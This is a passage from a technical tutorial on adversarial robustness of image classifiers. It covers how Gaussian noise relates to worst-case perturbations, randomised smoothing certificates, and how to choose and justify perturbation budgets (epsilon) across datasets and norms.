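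*DINOv3* (2025) reports an ImageNet-C score of 19.6 for a model with seven billion parameters, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor, DINOv2 (lower is better). The score covers all the corruptions together, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better results on noise.

Li and colleagues doubt that such improvements show robustness to unfamiliar images. ImageNet-C tested models on corruptions absent from their training data, but many recent models are trained on huge collections of web images, which already include noisy and blurred ones. The team easily found examples in one such collection, LAION-400M. They also found that recent models' scores were levelling off on ImageNet-C but still differed widely on the team's own distortions.

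If a classifier saw noise in training, a good noise score may not predict how it will handle some other disturbance. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the classifier works with noisy photographs.

### Random noise against a chosen change

Gaussian noise can be much larger than an adversarial perturbation and still cause fewer errors. The linear classifier from the FGSM example, which has 3,072 weights of 0.01 or −0.01 and a clean score of 0.1205, shows how much larger the noise can be.

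Noise changes the score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. A sum of independent normal draws is itself normal, and here its standard deviation is σ times the L2 norm of the weights:

σ × 0.01 × √3072 ≈ 0.554σ

The label flips when the sum falls below −0.1205. Ignoring clipping, the probability of this is

error = Φ(−0.1205 / 0.554σ) = Φ(−0.217 / σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is below t. The number 0.217 is the L2 distance from the image to the decision boundary, and the same rule holds for any linear classifier with two classes:

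error = Φ(−distance / σ)

At σ = 0.10, this gives a probability of Φ(−2.17), or about 1.5%, that the noise flips the label. Moving every value by just over 1/255 against the sign of its weight flips the label every time. That perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.217, while the noise has a typical L2 norm of 0.10 × √3072, or 5.54, which is about 25 times as large.

Only one direction in the space of images, the direction of the weights, affects the score. The chosen perturbation lies entirely along it, while noise spreads its length evenly over 3,072 perpendicular directions, 3,071 of which have no effect on the score.

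The error rate also falls very quickly as σ gets smaller.

| σ | Share of draws that flip the label |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | about 1 in 37 million |
| 0.06 | 0.015% |
| 0.08 | 0.33% |
| 0.09 | 0.79% |
| 0.10 | 1.5% |

The five noise levels are those of CIFAR-10-C. A thousand draws at level 1 would almost certainly produce no errors, although changing the image by barely one brightness step can cause one. However large σ gets, this classifier's error rate never exceeds 50%, because half of all draws raise the score.

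### Whether real networks follow the rule

A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so the formula might fail for it. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that a similar relation holds if the boundary is nearly flat near the image. In that case, for an image with d pixel values, a perturbation in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the worst-case one to change the label. For an ImageNet picture, √d is almost 400.

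This agrees with the formula for the linear classifier. Noise whose length is √d times the distance to the decision boundary has a σ equal to that distance, so the classifier's error rate is Φ(−1), or 16%.

To check the theory, Fawzi and colleagues restricted an attacker to a random subset of m of the d directions and looked for the shortest damaging perturbation. Its length should be √(d/m) times the unrestricted minimum, so an attacker with a hundredth of the directions should need a perturbation ten times as long. On four combinations of network and dataset, the average length was within 10% of the prediction, even with a hundredth of the directions. For VGG-19 on ImageNet, it was 4% longer than predicted.

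Those experiments cover perturbations that are mostly random but still partly chosen. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise*, by Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), extends the theory to Gaussian and other noise and finds that its bounds accurately predict how deep networks behave.

Ford and colleagues tested the formula with Gaussian noise directly. Turned round, it gives the distance to the nearest error from the error rate μ:

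distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 would mean that the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. For each test image, the researchers found the σ at which noise caused 1% errors, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images lay close to the line the formula predicts. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, and its errors were farther away than the formula predicted from the noise results.

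The estimate can be far off for individual images. The classifier labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08, which predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. A targeted attack found one at 0.189, but an untargeted attack found a different wrong label at only 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for the poodle.

The robust MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues was a clear exception. Adversarial training made it more robust to small perturbations but did not improve its performance under noise. Ford and colleagues explain that this network violates the linearity assumption.

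The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how normal distributions concentrate, implies that if noise causes errors at a rate μ below 50%, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. If the error rate on CIFAR-10 is 1% at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images are within 0.23 of an error, although the noise has moved them by about 5.5. This holds for every classifier, but it bounds the distance to an error from the noisy images rather than from the clean image.

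The link also gives testers a way to check a claimed defence that takes little compute. Ford and colleagues used noise to test several ImageNet defences, such as JPEG compression and random resizing, that earlier work had exposed as gradient masking. None of them improved accuracy under noise. Since the noise test uses no gradients, masking them can't help a model pass it. A defence that doesn't improve accuracy under noise is suspect, but the MNIST network shows that it may still be genuine.

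### Why σ is not a budget

ε limits the size of the perturbation, while σ describes the spread of each random draw, so noise with σ = 0.08 can change a pixel by more than 0.08. The two are easy to confuse because both are small numbers on the same pixel scale.

The squared draws average σ², so for n pixel values the squares add up to about nσ² and the L2 norm is about σ√n. The norm hardly varies from draw to draw, because so many values contribute. For an ImageNet picture at σ = 0.08, the mildest level of ImageNet-C, it is 0.08 × 388, or 31, which is about ten times a common adversarial L2 budget of 3. At level 5, the norm before clipping is 147. On CIFAR-10-C, the norms run from 2.2 to 5.5.

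The gap is even wider in L∞. About ten of the 150,528 draws exceed four standard deviations in magnitude. At σ = 0.08, four standard deviations is 0.32, about ten times the common L∞ budget of 8/255.

Setting σ equal to ε doesn't make the tests comparable either. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 8/255 has an L2 norm of about 1.74, the same as an FGSM perturbation that moves every value by 8/255. But about a third of the draws exceed 8/255 in magnitude, so the noise would exceed the L∞ limit, and it would normally do far less damage than FGSM because its direction is random. A model's accuracy at σ = 0.08 therefore can't substitute for its robust accuracy at any ε.

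Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, report noise results as distances. They draw one noise pattern per image, strengthen it until the model misclassifies the image, and record the pattern's L2 norm. The median over the test set has the same form as a Carlini-Wagner result, but it is the distance to an error in a random direction, which is usually many times the distance to the nearest error.

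### Training with noise

Developers can make a model more robust to noise by adding noise to its training images. Rusak and colleagues minimise

E( J(f(clip(x + δ)), y) ), with each δᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²)

where f is the model, J is the cross-entropy loss and y the true label. Unlike adversarial training, this needs no inner search, so it adds almost nothing to the cost of each step.

Earlier attempts to train classifiers with Gaussian noise had given mixed results. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet from scratch, adding noise to every image with σ picked at random between 0 and 0.4. Rusak and colleagues started from a trained ResNet-50, left half of each batch clean to preserve accuracy on clean images, and tuned σ. They found that a single fixed σ worked best. Their network matched the previous best ResNet-50 scores on ImageNet-C and also improved on corruptions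 other than noise.

They then replaced the Gaussian distribution with one learned by a second network. This generator still produces noise independently for each pixel, but adjusts the distribution to cause as many errors as possible at a fixed L2 norm. They train the classifier and the generator in turns, and add noise from earlier versions of the generator to some training images so that the classifier stays robust to it. Adversarial noise training improved the ImageNet-C results further, again including those for corruptions other than noise.

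Researchers still disagree about how far the benefits of noise training spread. Ford and colleagues found that it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5%, averaged over the five levels, but lowered it from 60.0% to 54.0% in fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% at reduced contrast. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer that showed little or no change on blurred images after further training on noisy ones. The training methods differ, so these results don't refute those of Rusak and colleagues, but they show that a gain under noise is not evidence of a gain elsewhere.

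The size of the gain also depends on the file format. The published ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEGs, while running the code produces uncompressed ones. The table gives accuracy under Gaussian noise for the two Inception networks.

| Training | Noise added in memory | Published JPEG files |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| With noise | 67.5% | 40.3% |

The same training thus gained 27 points or 4, depending on the version of the images. At level 5 alone, compression that a person can hardly see lowered the noise-trained network's score from 57% to 10%. The network had apparently adapted to the exact texture of uncompressed noise. Anyone quoting a noise score for such a model should state which version of the images it comes from and that the model was trained on noise.

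Training with Gaussian noise does not eliminate errors on noisy images. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise at σ = 0.15, and it classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but 77.5% of noisy test images.

Researchers also disagree on how closely robustness to noise and robustness to attacks are related. Ford and colleagues found that noise training moderately improved robustness to small adversarial perturbations, and Rusak and colleagues found a slight improvement. Ford and colleagues also found that adversarial training improved robustness to noise on CIFAR-10, but Rusak and colleagues concluded from results on ImageNet that robustness to attacks does not imply robustness to common corruptions.

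### Randomised smoothing

Noise can also provide a provable defence against attacks, a result that Rusak and colleagues credit to Cohen and colleagues (2019). None of the four tests can provide such a guarantee. The defence, called randomised smoothing, turns any classifier into a new one. To label an image, the smoothed classifier makes many noisy copies of it, runs the original classifier on each, and returns the most frequent label.

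Suppose the original classifier answers "cat" on a share p of all possible noisy copies of an image, and p is above one half. An attacker adds a perturbation δ, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. For a given p, the shift lowers the share of "cat" answers most if the boundary is flat and at right angles to δ. This follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. In that worst case, the linear formula applies exactly, and the boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) away. The share of "cat" answers stays above one half until the attacker has moved the image that far. The guaranteed L2 radius is therefore

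radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.90, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.32. No perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.32 can change the smoothed classifier's label. The noise is much larger than this radius, with an L2 norm of about 13.9 on a CIFAR-10 image. The guarantee still holds if the noisy copies are clipped, because clipping can be treated as the first layer of the original classifier.

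A larger σ gives a larger radius only if the classifier can still recognise the noisy copies. If σ doubles to 0.50 and p stays at 0.90, the radius doubles from 0.32 to 0.64. If p instead drops to 0.70, the radius shrinks to 0.26. Developers therefore usually train the original classifier on noise with the same σ.

p has to be estimated from a sample of noisy copies, and the calculation uses a cautious lower limit for it. If the classifier labels all 1,000 copies in a sample "cat", we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of 0.62 at σ = 0.25. If it labels all of 100,000 copies "cat", the radius rises to 0.95, so a hundred times the compute increases the radius by about half.

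The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, and the original may still make errors much closer to the image. The guaranteed label won't change within the radius, but it may be wrong. The fraction of images with a correct label and a radius above ε is a lower limit on the smoothed classifier's robust accuracy at that L2 budget, apart from a small chance of error from sampling. Attacks on the smoothed classifier at the same budget give an upper limit.

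The guarantee is much weaker in L∞. An L2 radius of 0.32 covers every perturbation that changes each of an image's n values by at most 0.32/√n, which is about 1.5/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2/255 on ImageNet.

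## Choosing epsilon

The choice of ε can decide whether a tester calls a model robust or broken. The small MNIST network that Hummel and colleagues attacked with PGD had 93.90% accuracy at ε = 0.05 and 6.02% at ε = 0.20. Most testers take ε from a short list of conventional values.

### The usual budgets

| Norm | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.3 | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| L2 | no settled value | 0.5 | 3.0 |
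| L1 | no settled value | 12 | 40 |

The L∞ budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 come from the 2017 experiments of Mądry and colleagues. They wanted the allowed changes to reflect how similar two images look, but did not explain how this led to those values. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used 0.25 on MNIST, and Kurakin and colleagues had tried 8/255 on ImageNet. Researchers later tested new attacks on the two networks from 2017, and had to keep the same budgets to compare their results with earlier ones.

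The budget of 4/255 for ImageNet and the two L2 budgets became common as pretrained models for them were released. In 2019 Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues released the *robustness* software library, with networks trained for each of these budgets and several others. Croce and colleagues later chose 8/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5 for RobustBench's CIFAR-10 rankings, and 4/255 for ImageNet. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) used the L1 budget of 12 on CIFAR-10 in their work on models that resist attacks in several norms at once. An L1 budget of 40 on ImageNet is less well established, and Croce and Hein used 255 in 2022.

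Even the best models misclassify many attacked images at these budgets. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the top entry on RobustBench had 66.56% robust accuracy in 2021, and the current leader has 73.71%. The best robust accuracy is roughly 85% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 0.5 and roughly 60% on ImageNet at 4/255.

Researchers use smaller budgets for CLIP and similar encoders, which learn to match images with captions and then process images for other systems. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) mainly used 1/255 in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained encoders to withstand perturbations of 2/255 and 4/255 in *Robust CLIP*. Distinguishing between encoders without such training requires an even smaller budget, such as the 0.375/255 that Huang and colleagues used.

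### Converting between norms

The CIFAR-10 budgets 8/255, 0.5 and 12 permit very different changes. For each budget, the table shows how much each value can change if the attacker spreads the change evenly over all the values, and how many values the attacker could instead move from 0 to 1. The last column gives the largest L2 norm that the budget permits.

| Budget | Even change per value, in brightness steps | Values that could go from 0 to 1 | Largest L2 norm |
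|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | 76.5 | 0 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 8 | 0 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 2.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L1 12 | 1.0 | 12 | 3.46 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 4 | 0 | 6.09 |
| ImageNet, L2 3.0 | 2.0 | 9 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet, L1 40 | 0.07 | 40 | 6.32 |

The last column gives the largest L2 norm each budget allows. For L∞, this is ε times the square root of the number of values, so 4/255 on ImageNet allows 4/255 × √150528 = 6.09. For L1, the L2 norm is largest when a few values change as much as they can, so a budget of 12 allows √12, or 3.46, by changing 12 values by 1 each.

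An L2 budget of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 therefore allows every perturbation within an L∞ budget of 8/255, along with many others, such as moving three values from 0 to 1. A model that resists every L2 perturbation up to 0.5 is guaranteed to resist L∞ perturbations only up to 2.3/255. A model that resists every L∞ perturbation up to 8/255 is guaranteed to resist L2 perturbations only up to 0.031, because a larger L2 budget would let an attacker change a single value by more than 8/255. Testing how a model behaves under another norm therefore requires running the attack in that norm.

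The choice of L2 budget also depends on image size. An ImageNet image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same change to every value has an L2 norm seven times as large. Multiplying the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 by seven gives 3.5, which is close to the usual ImageNet budget of 3.0. Colour images of 64 by 64 pixels have four times as many values as CIFAR-10 images, so the same rule gives an L2 budget of 1.0. An L∞ budget needs no such adjustment to keep the change per value constant.

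### Pixel precision

The oldest argument for a particular ε starts from how images are stored. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a file with 8 bits per value discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier has no good reason to respond to a change too small for the camera or the file to record. For their ImageNet example they set ε to 0.007, the size of the smallest bit after the network GoogLeNet has converted the image to its own input scale. (On the 0-to-1 scale, one step is 0.0039, so a tester who copied 0.007 directly would allow almost two steps.)

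This is a good argument for very small budgets. If every change is below half a brightness step, the original and altered pictures are identical once saved. But the argument can't justify 4/255 or 8/255, because a file records changes of four or eight steps. It also depends on the equipment, since a budget of 1/255 is about 16 levels for a scanner that distinguishes 4,096 grey levels.

Goodfellow and colleagues extended the idea to MNIST, where each pixel essentially records ink or no ink. They argued that if only that distinction matters, a classifier should tolerate changes of up to 0.25 in either direction, a range half as wide as the 0-to-1 pixel scale. They added that people read the perturbed images without difficulty. For a pixel that is exactly 0 or 1, the argument would work for any ε below 0.5, because rounding to the nearer value restores the original. The argument fails for photographs,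 where intermediate brightness carries much of the information.

### Invisibility

Many researchers say they chose ε so that people would not notice the perturbation. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) observes that the choice is often arbitrary and that researchers usually justify it by looking at some of the attacked images. Few studies measure how visible the perturbation is to people who don't know what to look for.

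*QShield* (Azimi, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tests a network that combines ordinary layers with a simulated quantum circuit. Its budgets are meant to balance the strength of the attack against its visibility: 32/255 on MNIST, 8/255 on OrganAMNIST (small greyscale CT slices of abdominal organs) and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The reasoning is that nearly black-and-white digits tolerate larger changes than photographs. This is sensible, but 32/255 is less than half the usual MNIST budget, and 2/255 is a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, which other researchers have also justified by invisibility. The criterion evidently allows very different budgets, and readers can't compare robustness figures measured at the two CIFAR-10 budgets.

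Nor can invisibility explain the usual MNIST budget. At 0.3, an attacker can turn a black background visibly grey.

The perturbation's invisibility matters if a person will inspect the image before it reaches the classifier. If someone uploads an altered file to an automatic filter, nobody has the original to compare it with, and visible speckle may not stop the attack. The perturbation then only has to leave the content intact, so it can usually be larger.

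### Keeping the true label

Croce and colleagues explain that they took RobustBench's budgets from the literature, choosing thresholds at which no allowed perturbation should change the true label of any ordinary image. Otherwise, the test would count some correct answers as errors.

People have to judge whether a budget meets this requirement. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 model that now leads RobustBench, then showed people images on which AutoAttack had fooled it at 8/255. From this small study they estimated that human accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer fit their original labels. They also projected from many training runs that models' robust accuracy would level off at about the same figure.

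So a perturbation of 8/255 does not always preserve the true label on CIFAR-10, and 100% accuracy is the wrong target at that budget. The best model's 73.71% is still about 16 points below the estimated human accuracy, and the budget doesn't explain that part of the gap. The estimate is rough and depends on attacks against a single, unusually robust model. Attacks on an undefended model often look like meaningless speckle and may leave human accuracy higher.

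The evidence for MNIST is worse. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) searched for perturbations within the budget that would change the label people give an image but not the model's answer. Their automatic method changed the human label on about a fifth of the images at an L∞ budget of 0.3, and on more than a third at 0.4. Altering digits by hand at 0.4 changed it on almost nine in ten.

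An epsilon of 0.3 is enough to fade one stroke of a digit and draw a faint new one, which can turn it into a different digit. Ordinary robustness tests still count the original label as correct. A model with perfect robust accuracy at 0.4 would therefore misclassify most digits altered by hand in this way, and training it to resist larger perturbations would make this problem worse.

An L2 budget can also be too large. Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST network with L2 budgets up to 4.5. The network still had fairly good accuracy at 4.5, but they remarked that the perturbations could confuse even a person. That budget lets an attacker switch 20 pixels completely from black to white, which may be enough to close the gaps in a 3 and make it look like an 8.

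### Distance between classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) looked for a limit on ε that does not require human judges. If a cat image and a dog image are less than 2ε apart, an attacker could change both into the same picture halfway between them, and any label the classifier gave that picture would be wrong for at least one of the two. If all images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier could in principle label every one of them correctly under any perturbation up to ε.

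"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" reports that the smallest L∞ distance between training images of different classes is about 0.74 on MNIST and 0.21 on CIFAR-10. Half of each distance gives an upper limit on epsilon of about 0.37 for MNIST and 27/255 for CIFAR-10, so the usual budgets of 0.3 and 8/255 are both below it. On a version of ImageNet with broader classes, the smallest distance is about 0.18, which gives a limit of 23/255.

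These limits are too high to justify a budget. The L∞ distance between two photographs is the largest difference at any pixel value, and two different scenes almost always differ strongly somewhere. The measurement also covers only pictures in the dataset, whereas an attacker can create new ones. Tramèr and colleagues found that people changed their labels on a fifth of the MNIST images at ε = 0.3, which is below the limit of 0.37. A tester can use the distance between classes to reject an ε that is too large, but a smaller ε may still change true labels.

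### The grey-image ceiling

An attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, which limits robust accuracy to 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes and to 50% with two.

Contrast shrinks steadily as ε approaches 0.5. An attacker who brightens black pixels by ε and darkens white ones by ε reduces the difference between them to 1 − 2ε. This leaves 94% of the contrast at ε = 8/255, 40% at 0.3 and 20% at 0.4. Low-contrast images can lose all their contrast at a smaller ε. If all values in a set of images lie between 0.2 and 0.8, an attacker can turn every image the same grey at ε = 0.3. A tester working with X-rays or foggy road scenes should therefore check the range of pixel values before reusing an ε from another dataset.

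Ling and colleagues (2019) tested many combinations of attacks and defences on their platform DEEPSEC, in some cases with ε = 0.6. Carlini objected that such a budget makes no sense, since 0.5 is already enough to erase every image. If a model still has high accuracy at 0.6, the attack has failed to find perturbations that certainly exist, so the accuracy is not evidence that the defence works.

Croce and colleagues repeat three objections from Carlini's critique, that DEEPSEC used excessively large perturbations, averaged results over several attacks instead of taking the worst, and tested defences against kinds of perturbation they had not been trained to resist. The last objection also applies to the choice of ε. A model trained to resist perturbations of 8/255 may fail at 16/255 without contradicting its developer's claim. Testing it at 16/255 is still useful to someone who expects larger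 perturbations, provided that the report separates this result from the test of the developer's claim.

### Precedent and library defaults

The usual ε is the right choice for comparing a model with published results, but its common use is a poor reason to think it suits a particular application. Scionis and colleagues call the single ε in current benchmarks arbitrary, and changing it can change how models rank. When they varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places.

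Library defaults are riskier because they don't depend on the dataset. Torchattacks' default epsilon for PGD, 8/255, is about a tenth of the usual epsilon for MNIST. At that setting, the undefended MNIST network from Hummel and colleagues would have looked robust.

Changing ε without changing the other settings can weaken an attack. Azimi and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps of 2/255 on all three datasets. This lets a pixel move up to 20/255, which is ten times the CIFAR-10 budget and 2.5 times the OrganAMNIST budget. But the MNIST budget was 32/255, so a pixel starting at its original value could not reach the limit. The random start moves some pixels closer to the limit that would do the most damage, but moves others farther away. PGD therefore tested the MNIST models less severely than the larger nominal budget suggests.

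### A target drop in accuracy

A tester can also choose the ε that lowers accuracy by a fixed proportion, rather than basing ε on what people see. Duhme and colleagues choose the ε that reduces each model's accuracy to one third of its clean accuracy. For a model with 90% clean accuracy, this is the ε that reduces accuracy to 30%. They repeat this for every combination of model, dataset and norm.

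One study compared the shapes of perturbations under different norms, from L1 through intermediate norms such as L1.5 to L2. The norms measure size differently, so using the same epsilon for each would not have made the attacks equally strong. The researchers instead chose an epsilon for each norm that produced the same drop in accuracy, then compared how much each norm concentrated the change on a few pixels and how smooth the result was. Norms between L1.3 and L1.5 gave the best balance, and the usual L1 and L2 were mostly worse.

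Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, use a much smaller drop. They define the attack's success rate η as

η(ε) = 1 − (robust accuracy at ε) / (clean accuracy)

and look for the ε at which η is 10%. A model with 90% clean accuracy would then have 81% robust accuracy. In the same notation, the one-third rule sets η to 67%.

The study covers tables of numbers, such as credit records, instead of images. Its search goes as follows:

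1. Train an ordinary random forest, a group of decision trees that vote on the answer.
2. Guess an ε and use an exact solver to find which test cases have a damaging perturbation within it.
3. Compute η, and use the result to make a better guess.
4. Repeat until η is within two percentage points of the target.

The forest has no adversarial training, because that would itself require an ε. The researchers used the resulting ε to compare all the defended models. They chose a target as low as 10% partly because detectors would probably flag larger perturbations. With an image classifier, a tester would have to replace the exact solver with attacks, which may miss errors and so make ε too large.

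The two rules can give very different budgets for the same model. The MNIST network from Hummel and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 98.63%, so the one-third rule sets a target of 32.9% under attack. PGD reduced accuracy to 32.47% at ε = 0.15, so this rule gives a budget of about 0.15. The 10% rule sets a target of 88.8%, which falls between the accuracies measured at ε = 0.05 and 0.10. Linear interpolation gives an ε of about 0.064.

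The choice of model affects the budget even more than the choice of rule. The robust MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues had 98.8% clean accuracy, and AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the published version to 88.50% at ε = 0.3. This is an attack success rate of about 10%, so the 10% rule gives a budget of roughly 0.3 for the defended network and 0.064 for the undefended one. If a tester applied the rule to each network separately, both would have about the same robust accuracy, and the difference in their robustness would appear only in ε.

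A tester comparing models should set ε on one reference model and keep it fixed for the rest, as Gerlach and colleagues do. The value still depends on which reference model is used. On their larger datasets, forests with deeper trees generally gave a smaller ε. Brendel and colleagues similarly picked values that left about 50% accuracy, to make differences between attacks easy to see. Choosing ε to produce a target drop in accuracy works well for comparing attacks or norms, but it doesn't show that the perturbations are invisible, keep the true label or could occur in practice.

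### An empty bubble on a ballot

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma et al., 2025) studies classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. The attacker has broken into the company that prints the ballots and adds a faint pattern to an empty bubble so that the scanner reads it as filled. This attack requires the pattern to be invisible because the voter will look at the ballot.

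The researchers judged visibility by eye. On a screen, they could not see perturbations of 8/255 or less, and began to notice them at 16/255. On paper, they considered even 16/255 unnoticeable. A laser printer imitates grey with patterns of dots, which can hide larger perturbations. Requiring perturbations to be unnoticeable therefore led to a budget of 8/255 on a screen and 16/255 on paper.

For some classifiers, this difference determines whether the attack works. With digital images, a standard network called VGG-16 read every empty bubble correctly at 8/255 and every one wrongly at 16/255. But printing and scanning also damage the attacker's pattern. After the 16/255 images were printed and scanned again, VGG-16 made no errors, while a simple linear classifier still got all of them wrong. Someone who chose 16/255 because it is invisible on paper, but tested only digital files, would have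 overestimated how vulnerable VGG-16 is to a printed attack.

The acceptable error rate also depends on the application. Mahmood and colleagues consider a two-candidate race with a 2-point margin in which 12% of voters leave the question blank. They assume that every ballot carries the pattern, that it fools the scanner one time in ten, and that 30% of voters whose ballots then appear to have two votes submit them anyway. The losing candidate's share rises from 39.5% to 40.7% and the winner's falls from 41.5% to about 40.3%, which reverses the result. A robust accuracy of 90% would be excellent on CIFAR-10 but isn't enough here.

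Mahmood and colleagues also tested budgets up to 255/255, where an attacker can replace any image with any other. They used equal numbers of filled and empty bubbles and attacked VGG-16 with two loss functions.

| ε | Accuracy, cross-entropy loss | Accuracy, margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 100% |
| 16/255 | 49.2% | 49.5% |
| 32/255 | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| 64/255 | 0% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 45.3% | 0% |

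When the attack used cross-entropy as its loss, accuracy rose from 0% at 64/255 to 45.3% at 255/255. Robustness can't improve as the budget grows, so the attack must have failed. The model was overconfident, which made the cross-entropy gradient vanish. With the margin as the loss, accuracy stayed at 0%. The cross-entropy result was even more misleading for a ResNet-20 trained only on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, whose accuracy at 255/255 was 100% with cross-entropy and 0% with the margin loss. Neither model had a defence against adversarial attacks.

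Budgets this large have no use as descriptions of an attacker, but they are useful for testing the attack itself.

### Four or eight steps in medical images

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) chose ε for another purpose, to test whether networks for medical images rely on patterns that help them find the right label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Their ε defines "small" and therefore determines which patterns count as nonrobust.

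They used 4/255 and five sets of images, including chest X-rays and tissue samples, all reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. For each set, they trained a network and used PGD to change its training images until it gave each one a randomly chosen label. They then trained a second network on the changed images with those random labels. To a person, the pictures would look unchanged but wrongly labelled. If the second network nevertheless did well on ordinary test images with their true labels, it must have learned from the patterns that PGD had altered. It reached 59.24% on the tissue samples, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on the pneumonia X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. (These figures weight all classes equally.)

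The researchers also trained networks to resist perturbations of up to 4/255. Under AutoAttack with the same limit, these networks were between 57% and 74% accurate, while the ordinary networks classified almost no images correctly. The training lowered accuracy on clean images, from 88.55% to 76.08% on the tissue samples.

They cite RobustBench for 4/255, but RobustBench uses that value for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, whose images are the same size as theirs. Since precedent could have supported either value, they repeated the main comparison at 8/255. Networks trained to resist the larger perturbations had slightly lower clean accuracy. Networks trained on the relabelled images did slightly better on some datasets and clearly worse on others, but still far better than guessing, so the conclusion about nonrobust patterns did not depend on choosing 4/255.

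The comparison covers only accuracy on clean test images, not robust accuracy at 8/255 or doctors' judgements of the attacked images, so it does not show which budget is right for medical images. If the sign of a disease is only a few brightness steps darker than the surrounding tissue, a perturbation of 8/255 could remove it, and perhaps one of 4/255 could too. A hospital would need specialists to check this before treating either budget as a measure of safety.

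### A procedure for choosing and justifying ε

Suppose a tester has greyscale X-rays of 64 by 64 pixels with values between 0.2 and 0.8.

1. **Decide what the result is for.** To compare a model with published ones, use the published budget with the same dataset, norm, image size and pixel scale, and give comparison as the reason. The remaining steps are for a test that has to stand on its own.
2. **Describe the change that worries you, then pick the norm.** Use L∞ for slight changes everywhere and L1 or L0 for strong changes to a few pixels. L2 limits the total change and lets the attack decide where to put it. Note whether anyone will inspect the picture before the classifier does.
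3. **Rule out impossible budgets.** With values from 0.2 to 0.8, an attacker can erase every X-ray at an L∞ budget of 0.3, so the largest sensible ε is well below that. If two images of different classes are less than 2ε apart, lower ε further.
4. **Ask people.** Attack the most robust model available at several budgets, mix the results with clean images, and have qualified people label them without seeing the originals. If they get 96% right on clean X-rays, 95% at 8/255 and 84% at 16/255, then 8/255 is a defensible maximum and 16/255 is not. If the attack has to be invisible, also ask which images look altered, on the screen or paper that people will actually use.
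5. **Choose several values up to the maximum.** For the X-rays these could be 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Fix them before testing the models you want to compare. If you choose a value by its effect on accuracy, use a separate reference model.
6. **Adjust the attack to each ε.** Scale the step size with the budget, and check that the software applies ε before normalisation. For an L2 test, work out what the number permits: on these X-rays, moving every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 2.0.
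7. **Write down the reason with the number.** "L∞, 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale, because radiologists' accuracy fell by one point at 8/255 and by twelve at 16/255" gives a reader something to check. "A small, imperceptible perturbation" does not.

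## How errors change with the budget

An accuracy-budget curve plots robust accuracy against the perturbation size ε, up to the point where the model gets every image wrong. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) was an early proposal to treat robustness as a function of ε, but most researchers went on reporting robust accuracy at a single ε. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, looked at 22 papers from three large conferences and found that 12 gave results for only one ε.

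### Reading the curve

The curve of accuracy against the budget ε starts at the clean accuracy and can only fall or stay level as ε grows. The drop between two budgets is the share of images whose nearest error lies at a distance between them. The curve reaches zero when ε is large enough to cause an error on the image that is hardest to attack.

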